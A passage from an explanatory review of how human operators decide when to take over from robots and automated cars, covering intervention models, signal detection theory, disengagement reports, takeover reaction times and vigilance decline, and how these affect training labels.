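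Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft and using a robot arm to open a drawer, press a button and insert a peg. A program stood in for the operator and took over according to MILE's formula, which favours MILE. They tuned c so that the program had control less than 30% of the time. After 15 supervised runs, MILE had the best success rate or reward on every task, although HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius tied with it on the landing task and RLIF tied with it on the peg task. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, MILE matched the program's expert policy after 10 rounds of one run each and then surpassed it. The competing methods mostly fell short, but they were tested without the expert demonstrations they normally start from. When given some demonstrations on the drawer task, the methods that copy actions became competitive.

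A person then supervised a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The starting policy could not do this at all. With three supervised runs per round, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while the methods that copy actions hardly improved.

The most relevant test of the formula itself involved 10 people and the same arm. They watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, then supervised it without being told how often to intervene. They took control about 30–40% of the time, so a rule that never predicts a takeover would have been right 60–70% of the time. MILE's predictions beat both that rule and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, so the formula captures something about when real people take over.

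The formula does not capture how operators differ. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand, with one value per task, and report no results for individual participants. For the block task they used c = 70 and a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100. With these settings, the formula gives a takeover probability of about 24% even when operators expect the robot to do exactly as well as they would themselves. Differences between operators could account for much of this unexplained variation.

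### Stalled progress as a trigger

MILE's formula uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık mention this as a limitation, since people may watch for a while to see whether the robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of waiting in eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in total. They trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the robot's behaviour.

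The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. What differed was progress. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value of the state had levelled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a rule in which the probability of a takeover is high if

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

and low otherwise, where V is the value of a state, k is the number of steps the operator looks back and δ is the least progress the operator will accept.

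They tested this rule on human data they had not used to fit it. When the rule predicted a takeover, it was right 17.5% of the time, and it caught 60.6% of all takeovers. A rule based on how bad the robot's current action was did worse: it was right 11.4% of the time and caught 44.9% of takeovers. Random guessing at the actual takeover rate scored 8.4% on both measures. So lack of progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of its alarms were false. The comparison did not include MILE's formula, which has terms for belief and effort.

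The finding also calls for caution because the study's instructions may have partly produced it. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress, which may also be what they were told to do. Also, a bad action on these tasks mostly wastes time, whereas a safety driver who waited for progress to stall would brake too late to prevent a crash.

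The rule for when to take over affects which training method looks best, which matters because many of the results in the previous section came from simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six methods using four real operators and then simulated ones. Simulated operators that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real operators, but those that responded to bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it had with people. With only four people and two tasks, the exact match may be partly due to luck.

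### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator who seldom takes over may be tolerant, or may simply not notice when things go wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It treats every moment as giving the operator an impression of danger, a number x. In safe moments x varies around 0, in dangerous moments it varies around a higher value d′, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The operator takes over whenever x is above a criterion k. Then

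$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-k)$$

The hit rate is the share of dangerous moments in which the operator takes over, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments in which they do. Sensitivity, d′, is the operator's ability to tell danger from safety. It equals Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The criterion, k, is how much evidence of danger the operator needs before taking over, so an operator with a low k takes over readily.

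Suppose Ana and Ben from the earlier example are equally perceptive, with d′ = 2, but Ana's criterion is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.5. Each watches 10,000 moments, of which 1% are dangerous.

| | Ana (k = 0.5) | Ben (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments caught, out of 100 | 93 | 69 |
| Takeovers in the 9,900 safe moments | about 3,050 (31%) | about 660 (7%) |
| Share of takeovers that were needed | 3% | 9% |

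Ana takes over more than four times as often as Ben, although they see equally well. Most of each operator's takeovers are needless because danger is rare. If a developer treats every takeover as a sign of danger, Ben's labels are three times as reliable, but he also leaves 31 dangers unlabeled.

Either criterion can be reasonable, depending on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless takeover. *An analysis of the adolescents’ hazard perception when crossing road*, which measured how pupils judged traffic videos, expresses the criterion as β, the height of the danger curve at the criterion divided by the height of the safety curve there. β is 0.37 for Ana and 2.7 for Ben. Since safe moments outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, a criterion minimizes expected harm if a missed danger is 99/β times as bad as a needless takeover, which is about 270 times for Ana and 36 times for Ben.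 Operators who think mainly of pedestrians might well choose Ana's ratio, while those more concerned about annoying passengers might choose Ben's.

Research on ordinary driving supports the distinction between noticing and acting. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* reviews studies in which young novice drivers saw hazards about as soon as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond. Once drivers had seen a hazard, their response time depended largely on how risky they judged it to be. The total difference in reaction time can be large. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* reports a test, with no vehicle to take over, in which novices took an average of 3.58 seconds to react to hazards and experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds.

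One person's behaviour can also change when dangers become rarer. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) describe how drivers watching road videos miss more hazards, even very dangerous ones, when hazards are infrequent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites similar results from a driving simulator. As a policy improves from round to round, danger becomes rarer, so its operator may well start to miss a larger share of the remaining hazards, even without losing attention over a long shift. The developer would see fewer takeovers and could mistake some of the missed hazards for progress.

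### Operators watching the same run

Few studies have had several operators watch the same episodes, which is the only direct way to see how much they disagree. In most experiments the robot learns from its operator, so after a few rounds each person is supervising a different policy. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, which has this problem, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some of that variation may come from differences between the robots' policies.

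The best evidence is from Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They recorded a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnel systems and showed the same recordings to 27 people. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics and 5 were experts. The robot eventually got stuck or went the wrong way in every run. Each person could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, which ended the run. Jiang and colleagues later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

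Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. The experts knew that the robot often frees itself and gave it time to do so. One participant with intermediate experience allowed it 10 to 20 seconds against a wall for the same reason. In MILE's terms, experience had led these people to believe that the robot would probably cope. Experience has the opposite effect on ordinary drivers, who respond sooner because it helps them recognise hazards on the road.

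After novices' early interventions, the robot covered no more ground than it would have covered alone, but it covered significantly more after help from the intermediate group or the experts. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as experts (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), and the intermediate group was the least confident (4.2).

Expertise explained only about 7% of the variation in when operators intervened, according to the published analysis of variance. Differences between the four runs explained about 30%, and over 60% remained among people of similar expertise watching the same run. The figures imply that intervention times within such a group had a standard deviation of more than a minute and a half. The analysis treats all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so it can't separate lasting differences between people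 from changes in the same person's behavior from run to run. It may also overstate how certain the effect of expertise is.

The study also cannot show whether novices were worse at telling a pause from a failure (sensitivity) or less willing to wait (criterion). All four runs contained a failure, so there was no run in which every intervention would have been a false alarm. With only five experts, one unusually patient person could shift that group's average substantially.

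A much larger dataset exists for driving, but it was used for another purpose. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched six-second clips of motorway driving and rated the risk from 0 to 10. Between 200 and 300 people rated each of the 105 events. On average they responded to the same things, such as the following distance in the hard-braking scenes, which had a strong effect on the ratings. The analysis allowed for some people giving higher ratings throughout, but the paper does not report how large those differences were. Sequences of ratings that did not fit the group's pattern were removed. Some of those ratings probably came from inattentive people, but others may have come from people who saw the risk differently, and those would matter here. The raters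 also had no controls, so a rating of 7 doesn't show whether the person would have taken over.

### Why disengagement rates don't measure operators

Experiments are scarce, but public records from test driving may help fill the gap. A disengagement is the end of automated control during a test, whether the driver or the system starts it, and California publishes companies' reports of disengagements every year. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) cites rates in these reports from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 per mile, a 15,000-fold range, compared with the fourfold difference between Ana and Ben.

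Most of the range therefore probably comes from something other than the operators' criteria. Seegert and colleagues' own test, with a research vehicle running open-source software over 236 km, had 0.127 disengagements per kilometre, or about 0.2 per mile, and the 30 cases show what goes into such a number:

- The vehicle matters. Failures of perception, such as losing track of a bus ahead, caused 40% of the disengagements.
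- So does the road. Six cases occurred on the last part of the route, where parked vehicles blocked the lane and the car could not decide to go round them.
- Reporting rules determine what counts. Seegert and colleagues left out planned exits and faults before the start, and critics of the Californian reports complain of ambiguous definitions and inconsistent reporting.
- The operator contributes as well, since in six of the 30 cases a reviewer found that the car had been driving safely and legally.

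A single rate can't be split into these parts, and it can even rank two cars in the wrong order. Suppose two cars drive the same distance and each meets 100 situations in which an operator might step in. Ana supervises the first car, which meets 10 dangerous situations, and she takes over about 37 times, 9 times in danger and 28 times needlessly. Ben supervises the second, which meets 40 dangerous situations, and he takes over about 32 times, so his car has the lower disengagement rate despite meeting four times as many dangerous situations.

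### What happens when developers pool the labels

Large fleets need many operators, and developers usually train on all their takeovers together. The effect depends on what they train. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it rests on simplifying assumptions. K operators supervise equal shares of the driving. Operator k takes over at once in every state outside a permitted set P_k and never inside it. The policy can recognise the relevant states and can avoid them. For a state s, the share of operators who would take over is

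$$q(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[s \notin P_k]$$

where the expression in the sum is 1 if s lies outside operator k's permitted set and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that the developer has every operator's judgement on every state and trains a classifier to label states as safe or unsafe. A sufficiently flexible classifier trained with the usual loss will learn q(s). If both kinds of error count equally, it labels a state unsafe when q(s) is above one half, which matches the majority judgement.

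Now suppose that the developer trains a policy that must avoid every takeover. It can enter a state only if q(s) = 0, so the states open to it are

$$P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_K$$

which are the states that all the operators accept. In every situation, the most cautious operator sets the boundary.

For example, five operators watch cars drift towards the edge of the road. Ana takes over at 1 metre, three others at 80, 70 and 60 centimetres, and Ben at 55. The classifier puts the boundary at 70 centimetres, where a majority of the operators have taken over. To avoid every takeover, the policy must stay more than a metre from the edge, although four of the five operators would let it go closer. If another operator is the most nervous about cyclists and a third about lorries, the policy has to satisfy them too, and ends up more restricted than any one operator would require.

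Hiring more operators makes this worse. If their thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 centimetres and a standard deviation of 15, the most cautious of five operators takes over at about 87 centimetres on average, the most cautious of 50 at about 104, and the most cautious of 500 at about 116. The distance at which a majority would take over stays at 70 centimetres.

A policy that is only penalized for each takeover can be less strict. If entering a state brings a benefit b and each takeover carries a penalty λ, the policy should enter whenever b > λq(s), where q(s) is the share of operators who would take over in that state. If one operator in five would take over, the policy should stay out when the penalty is more than five times the benefit. In RLIF, no benefit offsets the penalty, so the policy has a reason to avoid the state even if only one operator in 500 would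 take over.

The classifier has a different problem, because ordinary logs do not contain every operator's judgement on every state. At 75 centimetres from the edge, Ana and the operator with the 80-centimetre threshold have already steered away. Only the three operators who accept that distance are still letting the car drift, so the log contains no objections there. Of the three who reach 70 centimetres, one takes over, and of the two who reach 60, one does. Takeovers form a majority only at 55 centimetres, where Ben is the only operator left and takes over. A classifier trained on the raw log therefore puts the boundary at 55 to 60 centimetres, which is closer to the edge than most of the operators would accept. A developer can correct for this by assuming that an operator who took over at one metre would also object at any smaller distance. This assumption is reasonable for a steady drift,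 but less so when the car may be moving over for a cyclist.

### Several people labelling the same episode

One remedy is to have several people watch a recording and vote, which cancels out some individual error. Suppose three people each have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1, so that each catches 84% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 16% of safe moments. If their errors are independent, a majority vote raises the first rate to 93% and lowers the second to 7%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3. If 1% of moments are dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 5% to 12%.

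Voting doesn't correct errors that most people share. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tunnels, the robot chose a long passage that it had already explored over a short unexplored one, and only a few participants noticed. A majority vote would have labelled that choice as acceptable. Voting also produces labels that reflect the middle criterion in the group, which needn't be the right one for the task. If the group is mainly novices, that will be a novice's criterion.

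Unlike the operator, reviewers who watch a recording have no controls, feel no motion and face no risk, but they can check the logs to see what the car had detected. Seegert and colleagues had a single expert review their 30 disengagements this way, and they acknowledge that the severity ratings are subjective. A second reviewer would have shown how much the ratings depend on who gives them. They suggest adding objective measures such as the time to collision, which works for near misses but doesn't help when a car is stuck behind a parked van.

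### Giving each operator a threshold

A developer could estimate the differences between operators instead of averaging over them, by fitting a separate c for each person in MILE or a separate δ for each person in Teegavarapu and colleagues' rule. Neither team tried this. Teegavarapu and colleagues deliberately fitted one set of values to all participants and tasks so that the rule would carry over to new tasks.

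In MILE's formula, the effort c and the expected value of the robot's action appear only as a sum, so an operator who finds the controls awkward and one who trusts the robot a little more in every state produce exactly the same takeovers. To tell them apart, the developer would have to measure something else, for instance by asking operators to predict what the robot will do next, or by making the controls easier and seeing whose takeovers change. This matters because better controls would help with awkwardness but not with misplaced trust.

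The other difficulty is that a threshold estimated from ordinary shifts also reflects the car and the route. Showing every operator the same test clips would solve this with fairly little effort. On 100 harmless clips, Ana would raise about 31 false alarms and Ben about 7, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Measuring their sensitivity would also require dangerous clips. Even once the thresholds are known, the developer must decide which one the policy should follow, and that depends on how many needless takeovers a prevented accident is worth.

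### Modelling the reliability of annotators

Statistical models of annotator reliability go further and weight each person's judgement by how informative it is. If h_k is operator k's hit rate and f_k the false-alarm rate, and the operators err independently, then

$$\text{odds of danger} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{k} L_k$$

where L_k is h_k/f_k if operator k takes over and (1 − h_k)/(1 − f_k) if not. Suppose Ana and Ben watch the same clip, with danger in 1% of clips. If both would take over, the probability of danger is 24%, compared with 3% from Ana's takeover alone and 9% from Ben's. If Ana would take over and Ben wouldn't, their judgements cancel out and the probability stays at 1%. If neither would, it drops to about 0.03%. This is a better use of disagreement than a vote, which would end in a tie.

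The rates are usually unknown, but the model can estimate them from how often people agree if enough people label the same clips. With two people, there are five unknowns (two rates for each person and the share of clips that are dangerous) but only three independent proportions in the data. With three people, there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions, which is just enough. An ordinary takeover log has only one operator per episode, so the method needs additional labelling.

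Even then, the model infers reliability from agreement. If most operators distrust a car in the same harmless situation, it will treat their shared mistake as accurate and rate the one person who judges the car correctly as less reliable. Five of the six needless disengagements in Seegert and colleagues' test happened as the car approached an object it had already detected, and many drivers might make the same mistake there. A set of clips with known outcomes, from simulation or replay, would guard against this. None of the studies described in this section trained a policy on several operators' labels for the same episodes, so for now the case for voting, individual thresholds and reliability models rests on calculations like these.

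## How late people take over, and how attention fades over a shift

Carla, the operator who was checking a mirror while her car drifted, took the wheel 1.5 seconds late. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 22.5 metres in that time. If its policy acts ten times a second, the log contains 15 steps in which the car was already drifting and nobody had taken over. A training method that treats the absence of a takeover as approval will label all 15 as acceptable, unless its pre-takeover window covers them.

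A delay like Carla's builds up in stages. The operator has to notice the error, judge that it warrants a takeover and move a hand or foot to the controls, and then the vehicle has to release control. A remote operator, who watches through cameras and steers over a network, also has to wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to travel back. The whole delay is

$$d = t_{notice} + t_{judge} + t_{move} + t_{transfer} + t_{picture} + t_{command}$$

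where the last two terms are close to zero for someone sitting in the car. Ben's choice to let the car run closer to the edge would show up in the second term.

Network and display lag also distorts the corrections. Suppose the picture reaches the operator 0.2 seconds late and commands take another 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. Even a perfectly attentive operator then takes over 0.3 seconds later than the same person would in the car. The lag continues after the takeover, so if the log pairs each command with the camera image from the moment of execution, that image is 0.3 seconds newer than the one the operator was responding to. Developers can measure this lag from timestamps and shift the log to compensate, but they have no timestamp for when the operator noticed the problem.

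### California's reaction times

The noticing stage depends heavily on whether an alarm sounds. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes transitions that the automated system starts, usually with a warning, from those that the driver starts. The training methods described so far learn mostly from transitions that the human starts, because their operators watch a policy that gives no warning when it fails. But the best-known measurements from real test driving are of transitions that the system starts.

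These measurements come from California's disengagement reports. Early versions of the reports had to include how long the driver took to assume manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, 2019), which analysed the times reported from 2015 through 2017. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) examined the first year of reports and found exact times from only two companies. The mean was 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures at Google (standard deviation 0.53) and 0.84 seconds over 487 failures at Mercedes-Benz (standard deviation 0.90). *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues) added another year of reports and found an average of 0.85 seconds across all manufacturers.

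The averages are similar, but individual reaction times vary widely. Reaction times can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that most drivers reacted quickly and a few took much longer. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) shows the same pattern in its breakdown by manufacturer. The paper refers to the companies by letter, but readers can identify them from their mileages.

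| Company | Average after an alarm | Longest | Driver-initiated takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | no time given |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0.86 s | 7.95 s | no time given |
| Nissan | under 1 s | 4 s | 0 s |
| Delphi | under 1 s | under 1 s | no time given |
| Volkswagen | 3.06 s | 21 s | no time given |
| Bosch | no time given | no time given | no time given |

Volkswagen's average leaves out three takeover times that Lv and colleagues treated as outliers: 29 seconds, 737 seconds and 14,284 seconds. The last is almost four hours, and Banerjee and colleagues suspect it was measured incorrectly. Including all three would raise the average to about a minute, if Volkswagen timed each of its 261 disengagements.

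Some of the differences between companies probably come from equipment and record-keeping. Delphi's operators kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the switch that cuts off the automated system, so they needed little time to move their hands to the controls. Bosch said it could not time every disengagement because some required no measurable input from the driver. Lv and colleagues also point out that there was no standard way to measure takeover time, and that the companies did not adequately describe their methods.

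California defines reaction time as the time from when the car alerts the driver to a failure until the driver has assumed control. This includes the time it takes to hear or see the alarm, but not the time between the fault and the alarm. When a driver takes over without an alarm, the definition provides no starting point, so most companies gave no time for these takeovers and Nissan entered zero. A developer who used Nissan's zeros to correct the timing of safety labels would be assuming that people notice errors instantly.

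This gap affects a large share of the data. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers initiated 50% of disengagements at Waymo (formerly Google's project), 53% at Mercedes-Benz and 46% at Nissan.

The average of about 0.84 seconds is therefore better read as the time a trained operator takes to respond after an alarm. It is almost the same as the 0.82 seconds that Dixit and colleagues cite for drivers braking in ordinary test vehicles. In the braking research, people driving their own cars took about 0.27 seconds longer, so owners supervising a self-driving car may need more than 0.84 seconds even after an alarm.

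### Alarms in other experiments

Takeover times are longer and more varied in the wider experimental literature. Papadimitriou and colleagues report the results of a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), in which the mean was 2.72 seconds, the standard deviation 1.45 seconds and the range 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean is more than three times the Californian one. Several conditions changed it:

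- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.
- A visual task unrelated to driving added 0.29 seconds.
- An audible or tactile request shortened the time by 1.41 seconds.
- People who had already taken over once were 1.00 second faster the next time.

Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which each additional second before the system reached its limit lengthened takeover time by 0.27 seconds. These experiments usually allow about five to nine seconds, according to the human-factors website Visual Expert, so some of the 2.72 seconds may reflect drivers who had no need to hurry. Hand position also accounts for part of the difference. Papadimitriou and colleagues give baseline times of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds just to touch the steering wheel in cars that let the driver look away, and a test driver whose hands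 are already on the wheel can skip that step.

A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet have the situation under control. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a longer measure, time to control, which ends only when the driver no longer needs to brake to avoid a collision. For *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro tested 40 drivers in a simulator that gave both a sound and a visual warning when its automation failed. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails*, which describes the study, half of the drivers reported not seeing the visual warning. More than three-quarters accelerated and steered after taking over instead of braking, and a third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. If a developer asks operators when they first noticed a problem, their answers will probably be no more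 reliable.

### When no alarm sounds

There is less evidence on unprompted takeovers, partly because someone has to decide when the error began. In Liu and colleagues' study, the operator had no alarm and took about two seconds on average to react to a robot arm's mistakes.

Realtime Technologies (2022), which makes driving simulators, describes a more demanding test. On a curve, at about 30 miles per hour, a simulated car lost track of the lane markings and steered into oncoming traffic. The driver had 2.2 seconds to prevent a head-on crash. Someone who reacted within 0.84 seconds would have had well over a second left to steer back, yet 53% of the drivers in the automated group crashed. Almost all of those aged 65 or over did, and 44% of the older drivers could not react at all. This is a company's promotional account of its own product, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But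 it shows why reaction times measured from an alarm can't be assumed to apply to a failure with no alarm. In Favaro's study, where an alarm sounded, age made no clear difference to response times.

Supervision may also delay the response by changing how people look for danger. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared manual driving in a simulator with supervising automation that steered and controlled the speed. Most drivers acted before a hazard became urgent when they were driving manually, but tended to wait and react when they were supervising. This could happen even to an alert operator who is watching the road, because a supervisor also has to give the automation a chance to respond.

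For safety labels, the difference matters most with small errors. An operator may notice within half a second that a car is heading for a wall, but a slow drift has no obvious beginning. The measured delay then depends as much on when a reviewer decides the error began as on how quickly the operator reacted.

### Attention during a drive

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare, unpredictable events. Psychologists call its decline over time the vigilance decrement. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested for this decline in a simulated automated car. For 40 minutes, participants watched the road for hazards that the automation could not detect. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly to the ones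 they detected. They also found the task demanding and distressing.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up by the same researchers with 60 participants. The simulated car drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy road and passed a car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Each car was visible for only a third of a second, and participants had to press a button if it was dangerous. Even in the first ten minutes, participants detected at best about 88% of the dangerous cars. By the last ten minutes, detection had fallen by 6% to 20%, depending on the condition.

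Most of that fall came between the first and second ten minutes, with no significant drop afterwards. If the same holds for test drivers, cutting an eight-hour shift to six would help their attention little, but swapping operators every 20 minutes might help a lot. The timing is uncertain, though, because hazards were almost twice as common in the practice drive, so participants may have started out expecting more of them and pressed the button more readily.

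The follow-up also measured false alarms, so its results can separate two changes. As the drive went on, participants became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones (a loss of sensitivity) and more reluctant to press the button (a shift in the criterion). The difference between practice and test could explain the reluctance, but not the loss of sensitivity.

Attention also fades when people supervise machines other than cars. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 people supervised several simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours, with automated help of varying reliability. Their accuracy declined on the more demanding of two surveillance tasks, especially when the automation was unreliable. This work is closer than supervising a car to the job of a remote operator who looks after a group of robots, and the result suggests that having several things to watch does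 not by itself keep people alert.

### Does it happen on real roads?

Results outside these set-ups are less consistent. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews on-road evidence that drivers respond more slowly when partial automation is on, and more slowly still in the second half of the drive. In a commentary on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, Visual Expert calls it a nearly universal finding that supervisors react more slowly the longer automation is on. But *Mind the road* (2025), which recorded brain activity in a driving simulator, found no overall effect of time on responses to hazards, only a slight slowing under automation.

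Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) studied distraction instead of time in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*. People did visual tasks of various lengths and then saw a road scene that might contain an imminent hazard ahead. The length of time they had been looking away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected the hazard. Glaser and colleagues suggest that such hazards capture attention automatically. This is somewhat reassuring for imminent hazards such as a lorry stopped in the lane, but it has little bearing on subtler errors such as a car waiting 38 centimetres too far forward.

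Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared classic vigilance experiments with published studies of driving vigilance and found little overlap between them. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and on-road studies. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a detection task to measure vigilance on real roads in drivers of four partially automated cars, but they write in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* that the task's accuracy for this purpose was still unproven.

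Hazards were also far more frequent in the experiments than they are in real driving. Participants in the follow-up experiment met 48 or 96 dangerous cars an hour. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo's test cars had one disengagement per 13,182 miles in 2019. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one about every 440 hours, or 55 eight-hour shifts. Song and Wolfe found that people miss more hazards when hazards are rare, so the experiments may understate how often real operators miss one. But real hazards usually stay in view for longer than a third of a second, which makes them easier to catch. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

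There seems to be good evidence that people get worse over time at detecting brief, subtle signs of trouble, but not that they get worse at noticing large, obvious hazards. This is a problem for training, because a well-timed label would be most useful in the early, subtle part of an error. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's drives lasted 40 minutes and Wohleber et al.'s sessions lasted two hours, so applying either result to a full shift with breaks, meals and changes in traffic is a guess.

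### Exhaustion or boredom

The two main explanations for this decline in attention imply opposite remedies. One is that watching for faint signals uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, so operators would need rest and an easier monitoring task. The other, which McWilliams and Ward emphasise for motorway driving, is that the job demands so little that the mind wanders. In that case, operators would need more to do.

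The 2019 follow-up tested these explanations by varying the workload. People who had to inspect a car every two seconds did worse than those who saw one every four seconds, the opposite of what we would expect if boredom were the problem. People also did worse when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next car would appear on. These results support exhaustion as the explanation. But performance did not decline significantly faster in the harder conditions, though with 15 people in each group the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a heavier monitoring load reduces detection, but weaker evidence about why detection gets worse as the drive goes on.

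*Boring and Demanding* suggests that both explanations may be partly right, and that a secondary task related to driving may help reduce the decline in attention. For instance, a remote operator could regularly mark the object that the robot should pay attention to next. The task would have to keep the operator's eyes on the scene, since Zhang and colleagues found that people take over more slowly when using a handheld device.

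### Growing trust

A third explanation is that operators stop watching closely because the machine keeps getting things right. Dixit and colleagues see signs of this in the Californian data, where reaction times rose with a company's cumulative miles (correlations of 0.16 at Google and 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz). Banerjee and colleagues found similar correlations (0.19 and 0.11), but their records largely overlap with these, so this is not independent confirmation.

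The trend is statistically significant in both analyses but very small. In Dixit and colleagues' figures, reactions are about a tenth of a second slower for each increase of one standard deviation in miles. That is one step of a policy that acts ten times a second. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, who used reports from 2014 to 2017, found no significant correlation for Waymo or Mercedes-Benz, but they had only 23 and 15 data points respectively, too few to detect an effect this weak.

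Even if the trend is real, trust is only one possible cause. The miles are totalled by company rather than by driver, so a new employee with no experience of the car is counted as having hundreds of thousands of miles. The easy failures may also have disappeared as the software improved, leaving those that take longer to deal with. As further evidence that trust matters, Dixit and colleagues report that months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones (a correlation of 0.73). They argue that drivers who see the system fail become quicker to step in. But a difficult route or a bad software release would raise both rates without any change in trust.

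Experience with automation may well make people less attentive for reasons they wouldn't describe as trust. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, found that drivers were more likely to report doing things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with partial automation. To the researchers' surprise, trust did not appear to influence attention. In Wohleber et al.'s two-hour experiment, people came to depend less on the automation over time, but their accuracy still fell. People could have learned that looking away for a few seconds usually has no consequences. A developer worried about inattention would probably learn more from a camera pointed at the operator's eyes than from a questionnaire.

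### Late, missed and withheld takeovers

A tired operator can react more slowly, fail to notice an error, or notice it but need more convincing before acting. The example below uses invented numbers to compare these effects. The operator starts the shift with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1, as signal detection theory defines them, and watches 10,000 moments, of which 100 are dangerous. Each row changes only one thing.

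| State of the operator | Dangers caught | Needless takeovers | Share of takeovers that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84 | about 1,570 | 5% |
| Slower reaction | 84, but each one later | about 1,570 | 5% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 69 | about 1,570 | 4% |
| Criterion rises to 1.5 | 69 | about 660 | 9% |

Slower reactions make labels later but don't change how many there are. If the extra delay were always the same, a developer could shift every label earlier by that amount. But when delays have a long-tailed spread, like the one at Mercedes-Benz, no single correction suits every takeover.

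When people become less sensitive to danger, they produce fewer labels, and those labels are slightly less reliable. Missed dangers nearly double, from 16 to 31, but total takeovers fall by only 1% because almost all of them were already needless. A supervisor monitoring takeover rates during a shift would therefore see nothing unusual.

When an operator's criterion rises, their labels become fewer but more reliable, like Ben's. This leaves as many dangers unlabelled as the loss of sensitivity does, but it also cuts total takeovers by more than half, so a supervisor would at least see the drop.

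Missed dangers are also the hardest fault to discover, because they usually don't cause an accident. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the operator in the driver's seat did not react in time. Based on a takeover log alone, the car's approach would count as acceptable driving almost until the impact. The collision exposed the danger, but if the pedestrian had jumped back, the same approach could have gone into the training data as acceptable driving.

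Test clips like those suggested for comparing operators could also show which of the three changes is happening, if the same operator judged them before a shift, at intervals during it and at the end. The clips would need to include slow drifts and other small errors as well as imminent crashes, because a tired operator may still catch every crash.

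## What a late takeover teaches the policy

A late takeover harms training in two ways. The operator's corrections start when the car is already in danger, so the policy gets examples of recovering from danger but none of the small adjustment that would have avoided it. Methods that mark the steps just before a takeover as mistakes also tend to mark the wrong steps, because the real mistake happened earlier.

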